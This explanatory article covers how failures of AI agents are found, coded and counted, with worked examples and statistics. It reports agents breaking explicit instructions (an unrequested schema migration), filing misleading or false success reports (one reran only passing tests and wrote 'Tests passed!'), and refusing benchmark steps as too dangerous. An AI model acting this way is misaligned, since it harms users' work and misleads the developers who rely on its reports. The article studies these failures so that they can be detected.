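# How the failures of AI agents are found and catalogued

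## What an agent failure is and what records it leaves

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a shell (a window for typed commands), a web browser, or an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another). Companies use agents to write and repair software and to answer customers. Because agents can act through these tools, their mistakes can change files, bookings or databases before anyone reads their output. The people who build and study agents learn of these mistakes mostly from the records agents leave and from the users affected.

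An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software around the model that manages its prompts, its tools, the earlier material kept in its context and the rule for stopping. Anthropic describes its own coding product in these terms: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the two parts work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with some standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness executes the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a message without a tool call. That message ends the work, though it may be a question, and the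 loop itself doesn't test whether the task is done.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first instruction until the agent stops. Its trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results; many papers call it a trajectory or transcript. A session is a series of exchanges between one user and an agent, and may contain several tasks.

### One run, record by record

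Suppose a small online shop stores prices as whole cents, and one of its code tests fails because the invoice for an order of 1,999 cents shows 19 instead of 19.99. The cause is a database query that divides one whole number by another, which in this database drops everything after the decimal point. The developer asks a coding agent to fix the failing test without changing the database schema, which defines the tables and the type of data each column holds.

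That request is the user message. The harness puts its own material before it in the trace. According to Bolin, Codex adds a note on what the agent's commands may access, any project instructions, and the current folder. The model's first message comes after the request and may be a line of text ("I'll run the test to see the error") or a summary of its reasoning. Codex stores such a summary beside an encrypted block that a reader of the log cannot decrypt.

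A tool call follows, with the name of the tool (the shell), its arguments (the command that runs the test) and an identifier. The tool result has the same identifier and contains the output: expected 19.99, got 19. The agent then opens the query and the schema, adding more pairs of calls and results. It could fix the query by dividing by 100.0 instead of 100, but it writes and runs a migration, a script that alters the schema, to change the price column from whole numbers to decimals. It reruns the test, which passes.

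In its final report, the agent writes, "Fixed the rounding error in invoice totals. All tests pass." Both sentences are true, but neither mentions the migration. The developer trusts the report and commits the code, adding the change to the project's version history. The run has already ended, so the trace doesn't include the commit or anything the developer later does with the code. To recover this later history, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) pairs logged coding sessions with the commits that followed and attributes each line to the human or the agent. The last record is the user's next message, "I told you to leave the schema alone", which belongs to the session but not to the run.

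Much of this is stored in ordinary files. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Other systems also record timestamps, costs or the permissions under which an action ran. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of such records and concludes that a detailed log does not necessarily hold enough evidence. The shop's trace, for example, shows that the migration ran, but not whether it altered a private copy of the database or the one that serves customers, unless a tool result happened to print the database's address.

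### Four meanings of failure

Whether the shop's run failed depends on the definition of failure. The narrowest definition is a failed check. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a study of errors in long runs, counts a run as failed if its final state does not satisfy the task goal. For most benchmarks, a program determines this by running tests or inspecting a database. The shop's run succeeded by this standard. Checks can also wrongly fail a good run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how the model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

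The run did break an instruction, and a check on the final state can easily miss that. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for runs that reach the correct end state but violate a rule along the way. On simulated customer-service tasks, about 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt, as were 78% of a Mistral model's successes on the airline tasks. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that had perfect benchmark scores, and reports at least one procedural violation in 48 of them. Some violations are minor. A common one in the Claude traces was sending text to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which the rules forbade but few customers would mind. Instructions can also be lost during long sessions. When a conversation grows too long, Claude Code condenses it into a summary, and Anthropic warns that the summary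 may omit detailed instructions from early on.

Agent failures can also damage a system, though this is much rarer in the data that exist. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, extracted 16,118 episodes from real coding sessions in which a developer corrected or rejected what the agent had done. In 90.50% of them, the agent wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust. Another 8.44% did damage that was easy to reverse, and only 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse, such as rewriting version history and deleting uncommitted work. These figures are approximate because the model that sorted the episodes matched the experts' severity label only 64% of the time. They also exclude damage that no developer noticed.

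Finally, an agent can follow the user's instructions and still not deliver what the user wanted. Tang and colleagues distinguish instructions (what the developer asks for) from intentions (what the developer means), and found that agents misread the developer's intent in 26.95% of episodes. One developer asked for pagination, meaning pages to click through, and got a page that scrolls endlessly.

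Small changes to the shop's run pull the four meanings apart:

| What the agent does | Check | Instruction | System | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the column in a private test database | Passes | Broken | No lasting harm | Has to undo the change |
| Changes the column in a database that other programs share | Passes | Broken | Programs that expect whole cents break | Has an outage to repair |
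| Rewrites the test so that it expects 19 | Passes | Kept, as worded | Unchanged | Invoices are still wrong |
| Finds no fix, explains this and stops | Fails | Kept | Unchanged | Has no fix, but an accurate account |
| Corrects the query | Passes | Kept | Unharmed | Has what they wanted |

Failure rates from different studies therefore seldom measure the same thing. Baumann and colleagues report that a model rated 87.5% of their coding sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success, and that users pushed back against the agent's output in 45.7% of turns. Both figures can be true because a session can end well after a good deal of correction.

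A single bad run is also different from a failure mode, which is a named, recurring kind of failure, defined clearly enough that two people would apply it to the same traces. Defining a failure mode is mostly a matter of separating it from similar ones. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), for example, uses "instruction violation" only when an agent breaks an explicit rule. It uses "execution deviation" when an agent departs from a plan it proposed itself, and "planning failure" when the plan was wrong from the start. Under these definitions, the shop's migration is an instruction violation, but the rewritten test is harder to classify.

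### Why an error log is not enough

When a conventional program goes wrong, it often throws an exception, which stops the program and prints an error pointing to where in the code it failed. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue that agents need a fuller record because they can fail without an exception, and many of their failures are visible only in the trace.

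Some agent failures start in a tool. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes responses that look successful but do not answer the request, such as a wrong count from a catalogue search with two conditions. Agents still reported the suspect count in 64.4% of the runs in which they were warned. The harness can also hide errors. In a case from *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a model rejected one of the settings sent to it, and the harness suppressed the error message. Every task was marked as failed after a single model call, but the log looked plausible, and anyone who read only the scores would have blamed the model.

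Strictly defined, a silent failure raises no error and draws no visible reaction from the user, but some papers use the term more broadly. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) applies it to code that passes its tests but is insecure, and reports 170 confirmed cases in 1,030 traces from tasks chosen for their bearing on security. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) applies it to any failure whose error signal never reaches a person in usable form. Wu ran a personal assistant agent for months and documented 22 such incidents, which lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In one, an error page got into the stored material that a model used to write a news digest, and the model produced an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that did not exist. A person looking at the output caught roughly 70% of the failures, while more than 4,000 automated tests mostly kept passing.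 The 70% figure can't be generalized to other agents, because Wu studied only one system, selected incidents that were silent, and classified them with help from an AI model. The incidents do show that a failure can last for weeks while every automated indicator looks healthy.

A failure is also harder to trace when its symptom appears long after the fault. The damage from the shop's new column type might appear only at the end of the month, when an accounting program reads the prices. Within a run the gap is shorter, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) still found a median of 5 recorded hops between the origin of a fault and its first symptom. On Who&When, a public collection of failed runs, the median was 8.5 steps where the agent had misread a tool result, though that figure rests on only ten cases. The step that shows the symptom is therefore often not the decisive step, which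 is the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run. Counting errors can also mislead, because a run may contain an error and still succeed if a later step offsets it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) treats an error as local for this reason.

The agent's final report is the part of the record most users read, and it is unreliable. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' closing messages with the state of the database on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. In 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs, the agent had told the customer that the action was complete. The share was only 3% in failed telecom runs, where the simulated user could check the result independently. Across all 9,876 runs, including the successful ones, about 6% were false successes of this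 kind. The final report can be false even when the trace records the truth. In a coding run quoted in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), the agent saw a test fail and wrote that its own change was the cause. It then ran a smaller set of tests that excluded the failing one and ended its report with "Tests passed!"

### Where failures come to light

People find failures through several channels, each with its own blind spots. Part of what follows draws on a comparison of methods by Anthropic.

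| Channel | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| People read traces | Subtle faults that no check covers, and the events that led to them | Runs nobody has time to read; effects outside the trace |
| Models read traces | Suspected faults across thousands of runs | Facts missing from the log; often, failures that look like success |
| User behaviour | Corrections, interruptions and discarded work in real use | Failures users do not notice; usually the cause |
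| User reports | Problems that nobody thought to test for, with a real example | The experience of users who stay quiet |
| Vendor disclosures | Causes inside the vendor's own systems, and effects across many users | What the vendor has not found or does not publish |

Reading traces by hand usually starts with open coding, which means writing free-form notes on each trace before choosing any categories. Models can read far more runs, but their output needs checking. When Tang and colleagues had a model extract episodes of friction from sessions, a second pass kept only 53.9% of them. The rejected episodes included some where the model had flagged the agent's conduct but the developer had not objected to it.

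Evidence from users comes from what they write and from telemetry, the usage data that a product records automatically. Explicit feedback is sparse and leans towards severe problems, and Anthropic notes that users rarely explain why something failed. A vendor or operator can investigate further and publish a postmortem, an account of an incident, its causes and its remedies. Wu wants every postmortem to state how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. Postmortems cannot cover failures that nobody has noticed yet.

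In the shop's case, a person who opened the trace would find the migration within minutes, but a model asked only whether the test now passes would miss it. The developer's complaint would count as pushback, and a developer who was annoyed enough might also file a bug report. If the developer instead restored the column by hand and kept working, the session log would contain no complaint, and the only hint of the failure would come from comparing the agent's edits with later commits.

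## Reading traces by hand

Learning which failures recur, and how often, takes many traces and a method for reading them, because a single trace can explain only one bad run. *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) describes a method that Husain and Shankar have taught to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers.

The reader starts by gathering traces of real use that cover different users and kinds of request. If the product has no users yet, the reader can run invented requests through the real system instead. The usual target is 100 traces, which Husain called "just a magic number to get you started", according to *Error analysis to find failure modes*, Strick van Linschoten's (2025) notes as a student on the course.

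The next step is open coding. The reader follows each trace from the request to the end and notes whatever went wrong for the user. In a longer FAQ, *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar argue that reviewers with a checklist overlook problems outside it, and that people's idea of a good result changes as they look at examples. A reviewer might at first approve of a support agent that passes refunds to a human, as the policy requires, and realise only after reading a few conversations how frustrating customers find it. The notes should also include faults that aren't the model's, such as when the agent says an order has shipped but gives no tracking link because the product cannot fetch one.

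In a long trace one mistake can cause many others, so the reader notes the first upstream failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a plan that directs all later work to the wrong module. The note should record the plan, since the later defects follow from it. This saves time but skews the counts. Agents make false claims of success at the end of a run, so these will seldom be the first failure in a trace, and a tally of first failures will undercount them. The rule is also hard to reconcile with Husain and Shankar's advice to leave causes for later, because calling one error upstream of another requires some judgment about cause. Where time allows, Husain and Shankar let readers tag every independent failure. The annotators of *AgentRx* (2026) did much the same, marking all the failures in a trace before picking the critical one.

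Axial coding turns the notes into categories. The reader groups similar notes, names each group, defines it so that whether a trace belongs is a yes-or-no question, and counts the traces in each. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests roughly five to ten groups. A language model can propose groupings, but a person has to check them. Husain and Shankar warn that a model might file both "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" as login issues, although they need different fixes.

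The reader then takes more traces and repeats the cycle until saturation, when new traces neither reveal a failure mode nor change an existing one. In May 2025 the course had students write notes on all 100 traces, which Strick van Linschoten thought might take about an hour. Husain and Shankar now require a person to read only the first 30 or so unaided. An AI agent then searches the rest for similar failures, and the person accepts or rejects its suggestions. They keep the agent out of the first 30 because its guesses can bias the reader.

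There is little evidence that this procedure works. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends it based on one observational study and one practitioner's method, and notes that neither shows in a controlled experiment that it improves an agent.

### Five notes and two categories

Suppose the shop's developer reads 20 traces of the coding agent and writes notes on five of them.

| Note | Category |
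|---|---|
| 1. Told to leave the schema alone. Ran a migration on the price column. | Unwanted change |
| 2. Asked to fix one date format. Also renamed three functions. | Unwanted change |
| 3. Report says all tests pass. It ran 4 of the 31. | Unchecked claim |
| 4. Says the discount bug is fixed. Never ran the code. | Unchecked claim |
| 5. Told not to touch the payments folder. Edited a file there. | Unwanted change |

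Notes 1 and 5 clearly belong together because the agent broke an explicit instruction in both. Notes 3 and 4 also belong together. Note 2 is harder because the developer had never told the agent not to rename functions. She could open a category for this one note, but she has to find and undo the change just as she would if she had forbidden it, so she defines the category as "changes something the user forbade or did not ask for". This definition is too wide because almost every repair touches a line that the user never mentioned, so she adds a boundary rule that excludes changes required by the task.

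The agent's report in note 1 left out the migration, but everything it did say was true, and the agent had run the test. The developer doesn't count the omission as an unchecked claim. She limits that category to statements the agent hadn't verified, and sets omissions aside until she sees more of them. She has now counted three traces with unwanted changes and two with unchecked claims. She should next reread the 15 traces she wrote no notes on, because she may have overlooked a renamed function before she had a category for it.

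### Origins in sociology

The vocabulary comes from the social sciences. In 1967 the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss published a book on what they called grounded theory. A researcher in this tradition collects material such as interviews, attaches short labels (codes) to passages, compares new passages with earlier ones, and builds concepts and eventually a theory from the codes, rather than starting with a hypothesis and testing it. The book gave little practical advice, but Strauss later described open coding as a technique, and he and Juliet Corbin added axial coding.

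Their axial coding related each category to the conditions under which a phenomenon occurs, the actions people take in response and the consequences. In the shop, this would mean asking whether the agent makes unwanted changes mainly when the permitted repair is hard to find. Husain and Shankar's version stops at grouping and counting. That's enough to decide what to repair first, but a team that wants to know why two failure modes often occur together will also have to examine these relationships.

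Saturation also goes back to Glaser and Strauss, and social scientists still disagree about what it means. *Saturation in qualitative research* (Saunders, Sim and colleagues, 2017) identifies four distinct approaches, which put different weight on collecting data, analysing it and building theory, so two studies can both report saturation and mean different things by it. People who read agent traces often want something more definite, namely some assurance that they haven't missed a serious failure. That assurance depends partly on how many traces they read.

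### How many traces are enough

If a failure mode occurs in a share p of all runs, n traces chosen independently at random will all lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one will contain it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Prevalence of the failure mode | 30 traces | 100 traces | 300 traces | 3,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
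| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

A related calculation applies when the reader has looked for a failure and found none. If n traces all lack the failure, the highest prevalence compatible with them at 95% confidence is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 0.05. That p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So 100 clean traces are compatible with a prevalence of up to 3%, which could mean 300 failures a day for an agent that does 10,000 runs a day.

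Reading about 100 traces is therefore enough to find common failures, but little else. A random 100 will almost always include a failure that occurs in 5% of runs, and a team that's just starting will probably have plenty of those to fix. But 100 traces can't show that an agent doesn't destroy data. In Tang and colleagues' data, a random 100 episodes would include one of the 11 with hard-to-reverse damage only about 7% of the time. Lowering the upper bound on a failure's rate to 1 run in 1,000 takes 3,000 traces without that failure.

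Waiting for saturation doesn't solve this. If 30 traces in a row reveal nothing new, up to 10% of runs may still contain a failure mode that the reader hasn't seen. Husain and Shankar treat 100 traces as only a minimum, and for rare failures they recommend a targeted search, for example among traces with many retries, unusual length or a particular sequence of tool calls. Such a search finds more cases, but the traces it returns aren't a fair sample for estimating prevalence. Husain and Shankar also keep some random traces in every batch to catch failures that the search criteria miss.

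The formula also assumes that the reader notices every failure in the traces they read. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, a practitioner's guide, warns that after hundreds of samples, tired annotators can miss up to half of the defects. If a failure mode occurs in 1% of traces, a reader who misses half of the failures has a 39% chance of spotting it in 100 traces, compared with 63% for a reader who misses none.

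### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

To find out whether a definition is clear, researchers have two people label the same traces independently and compare the results. The simplest measure is the share of traces on which they agree. For rare failures this is too generous, since two people who answer "no" nearly every time will agree nearly every time, however carelessly they read. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the definition that *Beyond kappa* sets out, it compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

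kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two annotators check 100 traces for one failure mode. Both answer "no" on 90 and "yes" on 2, and each answers "yes" alone on 4 more. They agree on 92%. Each has said "yes" 6 times and "no" 94 times, so the chance agreement is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or about 0.887. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), which comes to about 0.29. The same 92% can produce very different values:

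| Both "no" | Both "yes" | Only the first "yes" | Only the second "yes" | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 46 | 4 | 4 | 92% | 0.84 |
| 90 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 92% | 0.29 |
| 92 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 92% | −0.04 |

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it arises when nearly all cases fall under one answer, either because that answer is usually right or because one annotator favours it. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* reports the objection that kappa ignores expertise. Two experts may often answer "no" because they correctly see that most traces lack the failure, yet the formula attributes much of their agreement to chance. Other measures avoid this effect. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* compares several measures and finds that one, called AC1, stays close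 to the raw agreement even where kappa is negative. Tang and colleagues cite the paradox as their reason for reporting plain percentages.

Dropping kappa, however, can hide disagreement about a rare failure. In the middle row of the table, the annotators agreed on only two of the ten traces that at least one of them flagged. That should worry anyone who wants to rely on the label, but readers can't see it from the 92% figure. Kappa is also unstable with so few cases. If one of the eight split traces had been a shared "yes", kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.42. It is therefore better for a study of a rare failure to report all four counts.

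### The making of MAST

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) by reading traces by hand at the scale of a research project. Their paper, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, covers systems in which several agents with different roles, such as programmer and tester, exchange messages to complete a task. The systems ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now several generations old, so the failure rates are of historical interest, but the way the researchers arrived at their categories is still instructive.

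Six expert annotators worked through about 150 traces from five systems, averaging more than 15,000 lines per trace. Cemri and colleagues say the work took each expert over 20 hours, whereas a student on the course might spend an hour on 100 traces. The annotators wrote open notes, compared each new code with the existing ones and continued until further traces gave them no new insights. They then grouped the codes into a first list of failure modes.

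Three annotators tested this list by applying it independently to five traces. Their average kappa was 0.24. They then went back over the traces until they agreed on whether each failure mode was present, rewriting definitions and adding, deleting, splitting and merging modes as they went. Kappa was 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on another five. The headline figure of 0.88 is the mean of those two rounds and excludes the first. Some of the rarer modes probably appeared no more than once or twice in those ten traces, so the figure is weak evidence of agreement on any one of them.

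The final list has 14 modes:

| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Specification and system design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing conversation history; being unaware of when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning |
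| Verification and termination | Stopping too early; missing or incomplete verification; incorrect verification |

For the remaining traces, Cemri and colleagues used a model judge, whose agreement with human labels was measured on at most ten traces and reached a kappa of 0.77. The shares they first published (37% of failures in the first category and 31% in each of the others) therefore come largely from the judge. When *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, its dataset had more than 1,600 traces from seven systems, again labeled by a model. The number of traces that people had read closely was still about 150.

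Other researchers still use the list. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applies all 14 definitions and the original judge prompt unchanged, replacing only the judge model. Someone who borrows a taxonomy this way skips open coding, which could have revealed failures the taxonomy lacks. But a taxonomy that researchers write themselves can also have gaps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes its author's early taxonomy, which omitted the failure modes that dominated the project's traces, even though public taxonomies covered related ones.

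### One annotator or several

Husain and Shankar advise most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator" who decides what counts as a failure. For a tool that analyses legal documents, this would be a lawyer. Having one decision-maker avoids disputes between annotators, and a team that feels it needs five experts to judge a single interaction may have made its product too broad. They accept that larger organisations may need several annotators, for instance to serve different cultures. These annotators should label the same examples independently, measure their agreement, discuss the differences, rewrite the rules and relabel. If they still disagree, an expert decides.

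The first round of MAST is a good argument against relying on one annotator. Three experts applied the same written definitions quite differently, and none of them would have known this working alone. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four expert annotators also agreed poorly on whether agents had grounded their statements, with a kappa of only 0.398 (in Fleiss' version, which handles more than two people). *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* reports that values of 0.2 to 0.3 are common in practice. The paradox may partly explain some of these low values. Still, Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* points out that even a majority label hides how divided the raters were, and a single annotator leaves no record of disagreement.

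The case for one reader per trace is stronger when the aim is to discover failures, because adding a second reader means covering fewer traces. Suppose a team has time for 100 readings. One person who reads 100 traces has a 63% chance of encountering a failure mode that occurs in 1% of runs, while two people who read the same 50 traces have a 39% chance. If each reader misses half of the failures they encounter, a second reader can catch some that the first missed, but one reader covering 100 traces still has the better chance of finding the failure mode, at 39% against 31%.

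Research teams compromise in different ways. For *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026), a study of agents that look for security holes, two authors labelled what the agent was doing at each turn of 20 pilot traces and reached a kappa of 0.81. One author alone then coded what had gone wrong in the 67 unsuccessful traces, which is arguably the harder judgement. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), a model drafted labels for 1,184 failed runs. Two people then independently annotated each run, checking the complete trace and settling every label themselves. Because they shared a draft, their agreement may partly reflect it, the kind of bias that Husain and Shankar want to avoid in the first 30 traces.

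*Repair or Resample?* (2026) comes closest to joining the two positions. Three annotators worked independently, reaching a kappa of 0.62 on the main category of failure. A fourth then reviewed the trace and their labels, and could overrule even a majority. The study therefore has both a measure of disagreement and one person responsible for the result. Even labels made this carefully may need revision. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), researchers who examined a model's errors across a large body of text found ambiguities in their own coding rules and corrected some of the human labels.

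The number of annotators a project needs depends mostly on how it will use the labels. A team choosing what to fix next week loses little if its expert defines a failure category oddly but applies it consistently. If the labels will be used to publish how common a failure is or to test a model judge, people who never spoke to the annotator must understand them the same way, and checking that takes at least one more annotator. The second annotator can start with a small sample, since five traces were enough to show that MAST's first definitions were too vague.

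## Using language models to read traces at scale

Ruling out a rare failure can take thousands of traces, far more than a few annotators can read closely. Test campaigns at the UK's AI Security Institute produce thousands of traces, each dozens of pages long, according to the institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. Researchers therefore have language models do much of the reading.

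A word search is cheaper than having a language model read the traces, but it misses a lot. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges. Some had refused to carry out key steps, calling them too dangerous. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals and missed others, because models refuse in many different words. Word searches work better for standard error messages, such as the "command not found" that a shell prints when a program is missing. For behaviour with no fixed wording, researchers use a model judge, a language model prompted to label traces, and check its labels against labels made by people.

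### From a session to a record

Tang and colleagues studied coding agents using 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories (projects under version control). They took 14,789 sessions from chat histories that developers had exported with a tool called SpecStory and published on GitHub, and the other 5,785 from SWE-chat. About 12,200 sessions were in a code editor and the rest were at the command line. They used a single model, GPT-5.4, for extraction, checking and labelling.

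The researchers first turned each log into a numbered sequence of turns. They shortened the agent's long turns by cutting out the middle, which left up to 5,000 characters per turn in short sessions and as few as 500 in very long ones. They kept every user message whole because those messages are the evidence of what the developer wanted.

The model then read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth turn may make sense only alongside an instruction in the third. It had no list of failure types to choose from. For each breakdown, it wrote a record with a title, a description, a confidence rating and quotations with their turn numbers. The prompt limited records to breakdowns that the developer had visibly corrected or objected to, and prioritized precision (few false records) over recall (few missed failures).

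For the shop's run, the record would quote the instruction not to change the schema and the developer's later complaint.

### Two errors in the first pass

The first pass produced 29,896 records. Tang and colleagues read 100 of them and found that the model kept making two errors, although the prompt required evidence for every claim.

One error was to judge agents by the model's own standards. The model flagged an agent for making an unrequested change, or for not asking first, when nothing in the developer's messages showed displeasure. The other error was to assume that an agent hadn't done something because the log didn't show it. Many products keep file edits and commands outside the chat history, so an agent that wrote "I'll update the file" may well have done it, but the model recorded that it hadn't.

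The researchers added a second pass to remove such records. GPT-5.4 received each record with its quotations, without the rest of the session, and decided whether the quotations alone supported the claim. It kept 16,118 records and gave a reason for each rejection:

| Reason for rejecting a record | Error | Share of rejections |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may have acted outside the log | Blames the agent for what the log lacks | 35.68% |
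| Claims a misread intention, but the developer did not object | Applies its own standards | 19.60% |
| Criticises an unrequested action, but the developer did not object | Applies its own standards | 14.97% |
| The session ended before the agent could finish | Blames the agent for what the log lacks | 12.96% |
| The claim depends on project facts not in the quotations | Blames the agent for what the log lacks | 8.70% |
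| Criticises the agent's working style, but the developer did not object | Applies its own standards | 4.25% |
| The quotations contradict the description | Applies its own standards | 3.46% |
| The model mistook the shortened text for something the agent did | Blames the agent for what the log lacks | 0.38% |

Without the second pass, the study would have reported nearly twice as many failures.

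### How people checked the judge

Two experts then reviewed 200 of the remaining records. Every quotation appeared word for word in its session, and the experts judged that 93% of the records described a genuine breakdown (95% confidence interval 89% to 96%). At that precision, about 15,000 of the 16,118 episodes are genuine breakdowns.

Recall is harder to measure, because someone has to look for failures in everything the model did not flag. Two annotators rated 30 sessions for completeness on a scale from 0 (the model missed valid episodes) to 2 (it caught them all), and the average was 1.77. That's encouraging, but the rating doesn't measure what share of the real failures the model found.

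GPT-5.4 next labelled every episode on several axes, using a codebook that two researchers had developed over three rounds. The researchers tested these labels on 100 episodes, with some extra ones for the two axes that apply only to a few cases. Each labelled the sample alone, then they settled their differences and compared the judge with the result:

| Axis | The two people agreed | The judge matched their settled label |
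|---|---|---|
| Symptom (what went wrong) | 79% | 84% |
| Cause | 65% | 72% |
| Severity of damage | 71% | 64% |
| Where the damage occurred | 76% | 86% |
| Whether the conversation shows a resolution | 92% | 96% |
| Who resolved it | 85% | 88% |

People also find it hard to identify causes, because a log often shows that an agent ignored an instruction but not why. Severity is the only axis on which the judge matched the experts less often than they had matched each other. The judge put 90.50% of all episodes in the class for wasted effort or lost trust alone. If it did the same with about 90 of the 100 episodes in the sample, the experts must have put at least 26 of those 90 in another class, such as reversible damage or no harm, because the judge matched them on only 64 of the 100.

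Tang and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.8 to repeat the whole procedure on 500 sessions. It differed from GPT-5.4 mainly over whether an episode had only wasted effort or had done reversible damage. GPT-5.4 was more conservative about reporting damage, so its count of damaging episodes is probably somewhat low. Damage that was hard to reverse stayed below 2% with either model.

### What the 16,118 episodes contain

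The judge sorted the episodes by seven symptoms. About 30% of the episodes have more than one symptom, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Symptom | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a constraint the developer stated | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misreads what the developer meant | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Reports its own work inaccurately | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
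| Writes faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnoses the code or the problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Does more than the developer asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Issues a malformed command or tool call | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

In a typical case of a broken constraint, the developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. Inaccurate reports are mostly premature claims of success. One agent declared that ten out of ten tasks were complete, and the developer replied with an error about a missing database column.

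The judge could not determine a cause in 26.85% of episodes and in about half of those involving faulty code. More logging would help, since the conversation rarely includes the state of the project when the agent acted.

Only 9.33% of the episodes show a resolution in the conversation. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer had objected, and Tang and colleagues conclude that the apparent safety of these agents depends on developers watching them. That may be right, but the 91.49% figure is poor evidence for it, because the pipeline includes only breakdowns that a developer corrected or objected to. Mistakes that an agent noticed and repaired itself would mostly be missing from the data.

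Editor sessions had 0.132 episodes per user message, compared with 0.051 at the command line. But when command-line agents damaged a system, the damage more often extended beyond the code they were working on. It affected the whole project (for example, through a commit to the wrong branch) in 31.03% of those cases, compared with 12.70% in editors, and it affected something external in 7.82%, compared with 1.60%. The two groups used different agents for different work, so the interface itself may not be the cause.

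Failures also tended to persist within a project. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository also had an episode 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session with none.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes per user message fell. This may be partly because a growing share of sessions took place at the command line, where the rate is lower. Broken constraints and inaccurate reports each made up a growing share of episodes, though neither necessarily became more frequent. The share of broken constraints also rose in editor and command-line sessions separately. The rise in the share of inaccurate reports was not statistically significant in either group alone.

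### Correcting a judge's count

A judge's count includes false alarms and omits the failures it missed, and the two rarely cancel out. The correction requires two measurements. Sensitivity, another name for recall, is the share of traces with the failure that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of traces without the failure that it leaves unflagged. If the failure occurs in a share θ of all traces, the judge will flag:

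flagged share = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for θ:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 5% of an agent's runs. The true prevalence is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.02 / 0.77, which is about 2.6%. In 10,000 runs, this means:

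| | Failure present | Failure absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 208 | 292 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 52 | 9,448 | 9,500 |
| Total | 260 | 9,740 | 10,000 |

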